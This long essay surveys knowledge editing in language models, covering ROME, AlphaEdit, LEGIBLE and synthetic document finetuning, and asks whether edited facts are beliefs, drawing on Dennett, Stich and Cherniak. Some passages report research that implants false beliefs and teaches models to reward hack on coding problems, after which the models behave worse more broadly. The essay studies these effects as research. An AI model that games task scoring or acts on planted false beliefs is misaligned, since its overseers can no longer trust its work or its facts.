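$$P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; P(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Suppose 70% of the people from an architecture school are architects, and 5% of those from a music school are. If Arthur Green has a 90% chance of having gone to the architecture school and a 10% chance of having gone to the music school, the probability that he is an architect is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.05$, or 63.5%. An edit that makes the music school 95% likely should lower this to $0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or about 8%. In the experiment, the ideal reasoner treated an edit as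 a set number of new sentences stating the new fact, often 1,000.

Hase and colleagues edited the model by training a rank-one change to the second matrices of its MLP layers. This resembles ROME in the form of the change but does not use ROME's formula. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's, for edits that should have changed the answer to a second question about the same person:

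| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, such as where the person studied | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it, such as their occupation | 97% | 1% |
| The first kind of fact, about someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The second kind of fact, about someone else | 98% | 98% |

The edits succeeded and did not change facts about other people, but they almost never had the right effect on facts that depended on the edited one. In one case, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. Her most probable occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The model also gave a high probability to the new sentence about her education, but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". The second failure is weak evidence about editing, because the model had never properly learned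 what words such as "true" and "not" mean.

The score of 1% depends on a particular view of what the evidence supports. The formula for a person's occupation includes where they studied, but not how often the text had directly stated their occupation. This is reasonable in the artificial world, where each sentence stating an occupation is a random draw that depends on the person's school. In ordinary life, someone who had read many times that Coates was a Hollywood producer could sensibly keep believing it after learning that she had attended a different university. The model was also very small, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

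### Which facts should change?

It is often unclear what should follow from an edit, even in the example of Prince. Cohen and colleagues say that his mother should stay the same. But their description of how they generated their questions includes a rule that siblings have the same mother. By that rule, Prince should now have Carminowe's mother, or perhaps Carminowe should have Prince's. If the two are half-brothers with the same father, neither mother needs to change.

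Dong and colleagues discuss a similar case. If an edit makes A and B siblings, B might now have A's father, or A might now have B's, depending on which family adopted the other child. Each update is consistent, but they can't both be right. A benchmark that accepts only one would mark a model wrong for choosing the other.

Hase and colleagues argue that it is often unclear which other facts should change after an edit. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but there is often no agreed way to measure similarity. The problem is worse for more drastic edits. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and lied about it.

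Edits also lack the context that people use to interpret new information. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that someone moved the tower, that it was always there, or that the speaker is referring to a different tower. If someone moved it, the history of its construction in Seattle should stay the same, but if it was always in London, much of that history must change. An edit to the weights does not specify which of these the model should believe, or whether the statement came from a reliable source.

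Which facts should follow from an edit also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose a model is edited to say that someone graduated from a certain university, then tested on which city that person lived in. If the model puts the university in a different city than Wikidata does, its inference may be correct but still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues restricted some of their tests to avoid this problem. Probable consequences are even harder to score. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect estimates of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

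Each benchmark has to settle such questions somehow. RippleEdits uses handwritten rules and facts from Wikidata, and MQuAKE changes the chosen facts in a chain and holds the rest fixed. MQuAKE's WALL-E example assumes that James Watt still worked for the University of Glasgow, though if an eighteenth-century engineer had created a 2008 film, other things would presumably be different too. JNO needs a list of neighboring facts, and an audit of its lists for 200 RippleEdits edits found that 7.5% contained an error or a conflict. The artificial world of Hase and colleagues has exact answers only because they decided in advance which properties depend on which.

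This uncertainty makes small differences between methods hard to interpret, especially in logical generalization, where disputed family relations count towards the score. But it doesn't explain the worst results. If an edited model correctly outputs Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister and still outputs the right name for his wife, it should also be able to output her name when asked who is married to the prime minister.

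## Why do edits fail to propagate?

There are three main explanations for why a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't also place it in France. The edit may be in a part of the model that isn't used to answer which country the Space Needle is in. Small changes to the weights may not preserve logical relations between facts, wherever in the model they are made. Or the model may be bad at combining any two facts without writing out its reasoning. If so, it would do little better with facts it learned in ordinary training.

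All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The edit is in the wrong place | Success depends on which step of a question the edit concerns, and moving the edit helps |
| Small weight changes do not respect logic | Edits fail at every location, and fail for negation and reversal too |
| Models combine facts poorly | Unedited facts fail about as often as edited ones, and written reasoning helps with both |

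### Where the model looks up the second fact

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", and then Yoko Ono as his spouse. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for where each step happens in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took a hidden state from the two-step prompt and inserted it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. If the model then described Lennon, the state contained information about him.

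In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 on average, at the last token of the first step ("Imagine"). The final answer became readable around layer 17, at the last token of the prompt, so the model seems to look up the second fact in higher layers than the first. Across the six models, the method found the bridge entity in only 41 to 78% of cases, so models may answer some of these questions in another way.

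Suppose an experimenter uses ROME to give Lennon a different spouse. The edit changes an early MLP layer and takes effect when that layer receives the key for "Lennon". But his name does not appear in a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". By the time information about Lennon appears at the position of "Imagine", the hidden state may already have passed the edited layer, and the layers that look up his spouse are unchanged. An edit to the performer of "Imagine" avoids this problem because the song's title is in the question.

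*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes the same split within a single fact. The model retrieves the fact through shallow MLP layers at the subject when a question asks for it directly, but through deeper MLP layers at the last token when the fact is an unstated second step. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) is consistent with this. On 100 two-step questions in GPT-2 Large, early MLP layers contributed most at first, but a separate group in layers 17 to 22 was also active. The paper tentatively suggests that this group combines the facts.

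He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested the effect of location by applying ROME at different layers of GPT-J. In 240 two-step questions the edit changed the first fact, and in 359 it changed the second:

| Layers edited | Correct when the first fact changed | Correct when the second fact changed | Neighborhood score |
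|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

When the edit is made at a higher layer, the model uses the new fact less often as a first step and more often as a second. The second step improves even though edits in high layers hold up less well when the question is reworded. When asked directly for the new second fact in different words, the model gave it only 28% of the time after an edit at layer 20, compared with 80% at layer 5.

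Copying the edit into six layers raised the second-step score to 39.8%, but this is weak evidence that the model was combining facts. When an edit changes the second fact, the right answer is the word the edit inserted, and the neighborhood score's fall to 17% shows that the model was producing inserted words far too often. When the edit changed the first fact, so that the right answer was a different word, the extra copies didn't help.

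Unedited facts can also be in the wrong layers. Biran and colleagues collected questions that require two facts and that a model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and ran the model from there. For 32 to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one such move corrected the answer. Some of these successes may be luck, since there were hundreds of pairs of layers to try, but the result suggests that some facts are available in early layers and not in later ones.

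### Do small changes respect logic?

If an edit is in the wrong place, an experimenter could in principle move it. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) describes a more general obstacle. It examines what it calls the linear propagation assumption, the idea that a small weight change that teaches a model one fact will also correctly adjust logically related facts.

Let $s(q)$ be the model's score for a statement $q$. Its gradient, $\phi_q$, lists how quickly the score rises as each weight increases. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the score changes by approximately:

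$$\Delta s(q) \approx \langle \phi_q, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. Every change that raises the score of "The Space Needle is in Seattle" would lower the score of its negation by the same amount only if the two gradients were exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. Chang and colleagues measured similarities of about 0.85 in two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B. If the two gradients are equally long, a small step along the fact's gradient that raises the fact's score by one point also raises the score of its negation by about 0.85 points.

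Some of this alignment is unsurprising, because a fact and its negation usually end in the same word, and a change near the model's output can easily make that word more likely in any context. Chang and colleagues measured the gradients only in the last layer and the output step, whereas ROME edits a much earlier layer.

They then worked out what properties gradients would need for logical consequences to follow automatically from *any* small change, while unrelated facts could still change independently. They proved a result for each of three logical operations.

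**Negation.** Each gradient must be built from components for the pair of entities, $u$, and components for the relation, $v$. In the simplest case:

$$\phi(h, r, t) = u(h, t) \otimes v(r), \qquad v(\neg r) = -v(r)$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the two entities, $r$ is the relation, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one component by every entry of the other. Negating the statement reverses the sign of the relation component and does not change the entity component.

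"Paris contains the Space Needle" is the converse of "The Space Needle is in Paris", so the two statements must have the same gradient. If swapping the entities reverses the sign of $u$, replacing the relation with its converse must also reverse the sign of $v$, so that the reversals cancel.

**Composition.** To conclude that the tower is in France, a model needs both "The Space Needle is in Paris" and "Paris is in France". A model that handles composition must therefore at least handle "and". Let $F$ be the rule that turns the gradients of two statements into the gradient of their conjunction. Under the paper's assumptions, $F$ is bilinear, so reversing the signs of both inputs leaves the output unchanged. Let $u$ now stand for the whole gradient of a statement $p$. "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, which gives $F(u, u) = u$. The same reasoning applied to "not $p$", whose gradient is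 $-u$, gives $F(-u, -u) = -u$. But because $F$ is bilinear:

$$F(-u, -u) = F(u, u) = u$$

So $u = -u$, which means $u$ is zero. A model whose gradients were all zero could not learn from small changes.

Handling negation and converse requires separate components for the relation and the entities, as in a sentence. We would expect a model without these components to show failures like the reversal curse.

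The theorem on composition rules out a guarantee that edits propagate, but propagation may still be possible. A guarantee would require the consequences to follow from every small change, whereas an experimenter can look for one that works. Chang and colleagues also point out that propagation could depend on effects that the linear approximation leaves out. A typical ROME edit may be too large for that approximation, since Holmov and colleagues found an unusually strong signal in edited layers.

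Ordinary training also consists of small gradient steps, so the same theorem applies to each one. If models can still combine some of the facts they learned that way, the theorem explains why they don't automatically learn a fact's consequences, but not why they should do worse with edited facts than with others.

### How well models combine the facts they have

A wrong answer to a two-step question counts against an edit only if the model could have answered a similar question with facts it already had. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions from MQuAKE by whether the model knew every single fact involved. Their counts give these success rates for questions where it did:

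| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Even some correct answers may not come from combining facts. Liu and colleagues looked for the layer at which each entity first became readable. For questions with two facts, the order agreed with the account by Biran and colleagues. But for questions with four facts in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject (between layers 5 and 6). The model can hardly have worked through three intermediate entities by then. It may instead associate the words of the question directly with a likely answer. If so, editing one of the intermediate facts shouldn't change the answer, because the model didn't use that fact to reach it.

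Larger models are better at combining facts without writing out the steps, though not consistently. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, models had to immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Opus 4 still did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

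How a model learns a fact also affects whether it can combine that fact with others. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests a reason edits fail to propagate. In its experiments, models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled what they had seen in training, and always failed when it didn't. In the failures, the lower layers correctly constructed the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The upper layers had also been trained on the second fact, but had mainly learned to output it rather than use it in reasoning. On this account, a model must be trained to use facts as second steps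 as well as to state them.

Written reasoning should avoid these problems by putting the bridge entity into the text. In the MQuAKE tests, it recovered only part of what GPT-J had lost after ROME edits. However, it did not help the unedited GPT-J, so GPT-J may be too weak at written reasoning for these tests to show how much of the loss such reasoning can recover.

### Edited facts compared with ordinary ones

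*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) compared edited and ordinary facts in the same three models. In 213 two-step questions, the edit changed only the first fact. For example, an edit might make someone a citizen of Japan, and the question would ask for the head of state of that person's country. The right answer is never the word the edit inserted, so a model can't pass by repeating it.

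One of the methods in the comparison, *CaKE* (2025), trains a model on examples that use the new fact in multi-step reasoning. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without written reasoning:

| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Further training on paraphrases | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
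| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The models' general weakness at combining facts explains why they fail on about half the questions with ordinary facts. It doesn't explain why accuracy falls further, to 30%, after training on paraphrases. Examples of reasoning didn't help either. CaKE did about as well as plain paraphrases on these questions, and Shi found that CaKE's advantage on other questions came entirely from cases where its training text already contained the answer.

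AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers, did nearly as well as ordinary training. But it did far worse on questions where the edit changed only the second fact, as the location explanation predicts, answering 9%, 6% and 12% of them correctly in the three models. Cao and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-2 XL on 120 edits from RippleEdits. After ROME edits, the model correctly answered 22% of questions that started from the edited fact and 0% of those that reached it through another subject. Cohen and colleagues had found no such difference for ROME in the same model, possibly because the inserted word is the right answer to the second kind of question, so a lenient test could reward a model for overusing it.

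Shi then looked at the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5, before any edit, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of the questions. Training on paraphrases raised this share only to 38%, even though the model could now name the new country when asked. The next step therefore often started from the old country.

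To check that this was the cause, Shi replaced the hidden state with the one the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On fill-in questions, this raised the trained Qwen2.5 models' scores from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the models could still carry out the second step when given the right input.

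LEGIBLE builds this repair into training. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two states:

$$L_{read} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e$ is the original model's hidden state for the word "Japan" in "This is about Japan". With this penalty, the models combined new facts with old ones more often than they combined two old ones. All the percentages fell under a stricter score that rejected any answer naming the bridge entity or the old answer, but LEGIBLE still scored higher than ordinary facts.

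This result also limits what we can conclude from the theorem on composition. LEGIBLE uses ordinary gradient steps, so these steps can produce the right consequences when training targets the state that later layers use.

The improvement reduced separability. LEGIBLE preserved 46 to 66% of the models' correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, while AlphaEdit preserved 93 to 99%. The edits that disturbed other facts least were also nearly useless as second steps in reasoning. This conflict may be avoidable. In a smaller test, training on more examples of other subjects raised LEGIBLE's figure to about 80% without making the new facts less usable.

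### Teaching a fact through documents

Models usually learn a fact from many different texts, which rely on the fact as well as stating it. For example, a recipe uses the right baking temperature, and an oven manual assumes it. Synthetic document finetuning imitates this by training a model on thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true.

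In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. For the document method, they trained the model on 40,000 documents based on that description, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into separate claims and inserted each one. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 system prompts.

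They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, it should use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under challenge. In one test, the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked for an answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.
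- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact look like those for true statements. Slocum and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the fact in related tasks. Under challenge, the prompted models often gave it up, while the trained models usually defended it, sometimes by trying to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning before an answer did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs in Qwen3 32B.

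The exceptions were mostly facts that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Ordinary probes classified most implanted facts as true, except the most implausible ones. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe may respond to some peculiarity of the generated documents, such as how often they express surprise.

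The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short facts rather than a long description split into many edits. The documents can also state consequences that an edited model would have to infer. The description they were based on included possible implications of the fact, so some of the success may resemble ChainEdit's, where the method supplied the conclusions. But some effects were only remotely related to the fact. For example, a false belief about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

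Slocum and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the description. The form of the training was much the same, so the difference in generalization came largely from the text. They found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the models trained on them generalized better. This fits Shi's finding that training on paraphrases teaches a model to express a fact without changing the state that the next step uses.

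### Later tests of document training

Document training can also teach a model a general way of using facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a short statement of the relevant fact before each document. They then put new facts in the prompt in the same format. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences, it did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact's documents, but it abandoned the fact more easily when a user pushed back.

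The new facts were never in this model's weights, so they can't be lasting beliefs. But the experiment shows that much of what looks like a deep belief can come from a general ability to reason from a given statement. A model may therefore be able to work out a fact's consequences while storing very little specific to that fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on documents about a single false fact damaged a model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. Like LEGIBLE, document training can make a fact more usable while disturbing unrelated judgments.

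In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a weakness that the tests of belief depth had missed. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored to get credit for it) as acceptable. The model then approved of reward hacking when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged.

Jose and Stastny next trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way tend to behave worse in general, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct. Using a prompt during this training that said the cheating was acceptable largely prevented the effect. If the documents had changed what the model believed about cheating, they should have prevented it too. Instead, the models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25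 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat with neither the documents nor the prompt.

In a further test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the model show those views after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one. The belief in this case was about what is acceptable, and factual beliefs, such as which city a tower is in, may behave differently. But the result resembles the way original facts survive ROME edits.

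### What this implies about ordinary facts

An edit that fails to propagate is weak evidence about how the model uses the facts it learned in ordinary training. The same models use ordinary facts as the first step of a two-step inference much more often than they use facts learned from paraphrases, and the second step works once it receives the right input. Most of the difference is therefore due to how researchers insert the new fact.

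Ordinary facts have a milder form of the same problem. Ordinary training had left Qwen2.5 7B better at stating the facts Shi tested than at using them. Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts the model already had, without adding any information. On 203 two-step questions for which the model knew both facts, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, even though the rewriting had not covered any of the second relations. Further training on paraphrases of the same facts instead lowered accuracy to 57%.

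The results on location also suggest that an ordinary fact may depend on more than one stored association. A model seems to need access to the fact of Lennon's marriage in early layers when a question names him, and again in later layers when it only mentions "the performer of Imagine". An edit to an early layer changes only the first association. ROME may therefore replace something smaller than a belief, and a one-way link also seems to be smaller than a belief. If ordinary training produces both associations, it may do so only because the training text used the fact in both ways. These experiments show no mechanism that would keep the two in agreement if one of them changed.

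## Must a belief change what else its holder believes?

In the short film *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett argues that beliefs come in systems and that nobody can have one in isolation. He imagines a neurosurgeon who tries to write a single false belief into a patient's brain, such as that they have an older brother living in Cleveland. When the patient wakes up, the surgeon asks about siblings, and the patient mentions the brother. The surgeon then asks for the brother's name. The patient might make one up and add that he drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with a wife and two children, in which case the surgeon has inserted something that generates many beliefs. Or the patient might remember being an only child and wonder why they had said such a thing, in which case, Dennett argues, the surgeon never inserted a belief. A patient who went on claiming both to be an only child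 and to have the brother would just be fixated on a sentence.

Editing a single fact in a model is very close to this. After the edit that moved Pierre Curie into medicine, GPT-2 XL even confabulated in the same way, inventing a vaccine. But Dennett's surgeon wouldn't necessarily have to insert many beliefs. One new state would be enough if the patient could work out its consequences from existing beliefs, as anyone who believes they have a brother can work out that they aren't an only child. The example therefore suggests that a belief needs connections to other beliefs, but it could still be a separate state.

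### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes these connections by comparing beliefs with other states that carry information. People can tell whether a new sentence in their language is grammatical, but they usually can't say how. They presumably have states that store information about grammar and help cause the judgment. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

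Vision provides another example. When both eyes see the same pattern of random dots, but one patch is shifted sideways in one eye's copy, the patch appears in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must register the shift, but the viewer has no belief about it.

Stich finds two differences between these states and beliefs. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", because almost any belief can help lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes a certain rule of grammar, and also believes that if the rule is correct then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Someone whose brain merely stores the rule, as every competent speaker's brain might, will not reach that conclusion even if they share the linguist's second belief.

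Subdoxastic states are isolated in the other direction too. Someone could come to believe that a dot had shifted on their left retina because an expert told them so or they read it off an instrument, but probably no belief could produce the visual system's own record of the shift.

Stich allows that subdoxastic states may have ordinary contents and play a limited role in inference. A state in a language model could therefore represent that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and even serve as a premise for a few conclusions, without being a belief. Whether it is a belief depends on how wide a range of conclusions it can help produce.

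*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains a related point by the philosopher Gareth Evans, using the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to this description. A person with that belief may avoid the food, but may also keep it away from their family, take tiny doses to build up resistance, or take a larger dose to get out of an obligation. The person's belief can serve indefinitely many projects. Evans contrasted this with tacit knowledge, a notion Martin Davies also developed. Tacit knowledge of the principles that give sentences their meanings serves only one project, working out what sentences mean.

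Some knowledge also seems to have few uses, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that what someone does with it still depends on their other beliefs and desires, which might lead them to tell the truth about the plot, lie about it or say nothing. A model's stored fact about the Space Needle's location could likewise be a belief even if it had few uses.

Now suppose an edited model says that the Space Needle is in Paris whenever someone asks for its city, in any wording, but the new fact affects none of its other answers. By Evans's standard, this is like the rat's aversion. It is harder to apply Stich's standard, because his main examples lack both access and integration, whereas the model can at least report the fact. (Stich means conscious access, which these experiments don't test.)

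Stich's closest example is an experiment in which men saw two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found the retouched one more attractive but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if someone had directed their attention to them. Stich still denies that they already had a belief about the pupils, because the information was so isolated. A man who believed that her earlobes were larger in that photograph would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger. If isolation is enough to rule out a belief in that case, it should also count heavily against calling the edited fact a belief.

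In a later essay also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Smithies considers someone who is ready to judge that a rule of syntax is correct, and who believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it is, but who is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies distinguishes beliefs by their connection to conscious experience rather than by their integration with other beliefs. On that account, this person could believe the rule but fail to reason from it. But applying the account to a language model would require knowing whether the model is conscious.

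### Beliefs that people fail to use

People often fail to use what they believe. Ramsey and colleagues say that beliefs help produce other beliefs, and they make this part of the standard they set. Yet they also say that someone could have a long-standing belief that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that failing to connect one's beliefs is a normal result of how human memory works. In one example, Smith lights a match to see whether a gasoline tank is empty, though he knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. Cherniak explains the mistake with a standard psychological model in which people reason only with the six or so items in short-term memory. Everything else is inactive in long-term memory, which is organized like a filing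 system. Smith had filed the danger of flames under ways of lighting fires and the match under ways of seeing in the dark. Because he needed light, he recalled only what was in the second file.

Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. They apparently treated the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as theory, and never considered that molds might release something that stops bacteria.

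It makes more sense to say that Smith had a stable belief that the match had a flame and didn't use it than to say that Smith briefly stopped believing it. Cherniak argues that if failing to act on a belief meant losing it, people would constantly lose and regain beliefs.

Cherniak also thinks that some division of memory is necessary. Nobody has time to check a new belief against all their others, so people have to search by topic, and they will miss connections between topics. As Cherniak puts it, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." But if a memory had too many small compartments, too few of its contents would ever be considered together for it to count as a system of beliefs.

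The standard is stricter for beliefs that are active at the same time. Suppose Jones proves that *a* = *b* and later that *b* = *c*, but never concludes that *a* = *c*. We can easily understand this if he never thought of both results together. But if someone reminded him of both and he still said he didn't see that *a* = *c*, we would suspect that he was insincere or had misunderstood.

### Beliefs in fragments

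Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, develop a more detailed theory of divided memory. They contrast it with the web of belief, a picture associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine:

| | Web of belief | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One database | Many separate fragments |
| Revision | Takes account of all beliefs | Normally happens in one fragment at a time |
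| Contradictions | All other beliefs adjust to remain consistent | Consistency holds within a fragment but not always between fragments |
| Copies | One of each belief | Several fragments may contain the same belief |
| Beliefs that are hardest to change | Those whose loss would require the most other changes, such as beliefs about arithmetic | Those with the most copies, such as the belief that one is a good person |

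A fragmented memory would help to explain what Andy Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes as having information that is available for some purposes but not for others. (This is not the Egan who discussed Henry's forgotten beliefs.)

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), in which people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started. The sixth corrected this, saying there had been none. After ten minutes on another task, 90% of the people who had read the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. For example, one attributed the toxic fumes to "Burning paint". Yet over 90% remembered the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people had stored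 the report and the correction in different fragments, and that the question determined which fragment they used.

They also cite these findings:

- If a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then unlearns this in another, it salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first room. Similar effects occur in people.
- People were more likely to accept that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots if they had read the statement before, even if they could correctly name the skirt.
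- When experimenters showed people a face they had not chosen as the more attractive and said that they had, most didn't notice and went on to justify the choice.
- When people guessed twice at a figure such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The improvement was greater when the guesses were three weeks apart, which suggests that people had drawn on partly different information.

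This evidence varies in strength. Salivating at a bell may not involve a belief. People who defend a choice they never made may be inventing reasons rather than consulting a second belief. The two guesses could also be different samples from a single store, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat one database as equivalent to several if people can access only part of it at a time. They say they haven't refuted the web of belief, and suspect that the truth lies between the two theories. The warehouse experiment is harder to explain away, although its readers may have mentioned paint partly because the correction gave them no other explanation for the fire.

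Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that a belief can be completely isolated. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that beliefs can enter into inferences, and in their theory a contradiction between beliefs within the same fragment triggers revision. A fact that never combined with any other would not meet even these weak requirements.

They therefore disagree with Stich less than they first appear to. Stich's standard concerns potential inferences, and he accepts that people don't draw every inference available to them and may be unable to draw some. By this standard, a belief must be able to change what else its holder believes in a wide range of circumstances, but it need not do so on any particular occasion.

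### Separate in storage, connected in use

Propositional modularity requires a belief to be functionally discrete and to help produce other beliefs. When an edit to a language model changes one fact and nothing else, such as the Space Needle's city, the lack of change in unrelated facts is evidence that the edited fact is discrete. But the lack of change in facts that should follow from it is evidence that it has no role in inference.

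The two results may also have the same cause. If an edit merely attaches "Paris" to questions about the tower's city, it will leave other answers alone because the model doesn't use the new fact for anything else. To assess whether an edit has changed a discrete belief, an experimenter needs to look at both results together:

| | Consequences change | Consequences stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated facts stay the same** | What we would expect of a discrete belief | A separate item with little role in inference |
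| **Unrelated facts change** | Information used in inference but not cleanly separable | Damage without inference |

A fact can be stored separately and still affect the model's answers about other facts. Suppose a model stores the tower's city and works out its country only when asked. Changing the city would then change its answers about both the city and the country without changing any other stored item. Shi found a trade-off between preserving unrelated facts and making a new fact usable, but this may come mostly from the editing methods, since additional training examples reduced it.

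An edit may also fail to propagate because the model stores more discrete items than the experimenter assumed. The training text may have stated both that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States, and the model may have stored the two facts separately. Editing the city would then leave the country unchanged. A person who had learned the two facts separately might make the same mistake if they corrected one without thinking of the other.

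This probably explains some failures but not all, because edited models often gave neither the old answer nor the right one. A cleaner test would teach the model a fact about an invented subject, about which it had no old conclusions. In two-hop experiments of this kind, models sometimes combined an invented fact with an ordinary one.

### Occasional and systematic failure

Human failures have patterns too, so a pattern of failures is not enough to show that a state isn't a belief. Cherniak thinks we can partly predict human failures from how someone organizes their memory, and readers of the warehouse story went wrong mainly on questions about causes. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states behind what people say only imperfectly meet standards such as inferential integration.

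Smith failed because he was thinking about light. If he had been planning a bonfire, he would have remembered that matches start fires, and we can say he had that belief all along partly because he uses it on other occasions. Failures of edited facts depend more on the kind of inference. Facts inserted by AlphaEdit, for example, worked nearly as well as ordinary facts in the first step of a two-step inference, but rarely worked in the second. Rewording the question is unlikely to help if the layers that look up the second fact still contain the old fact.

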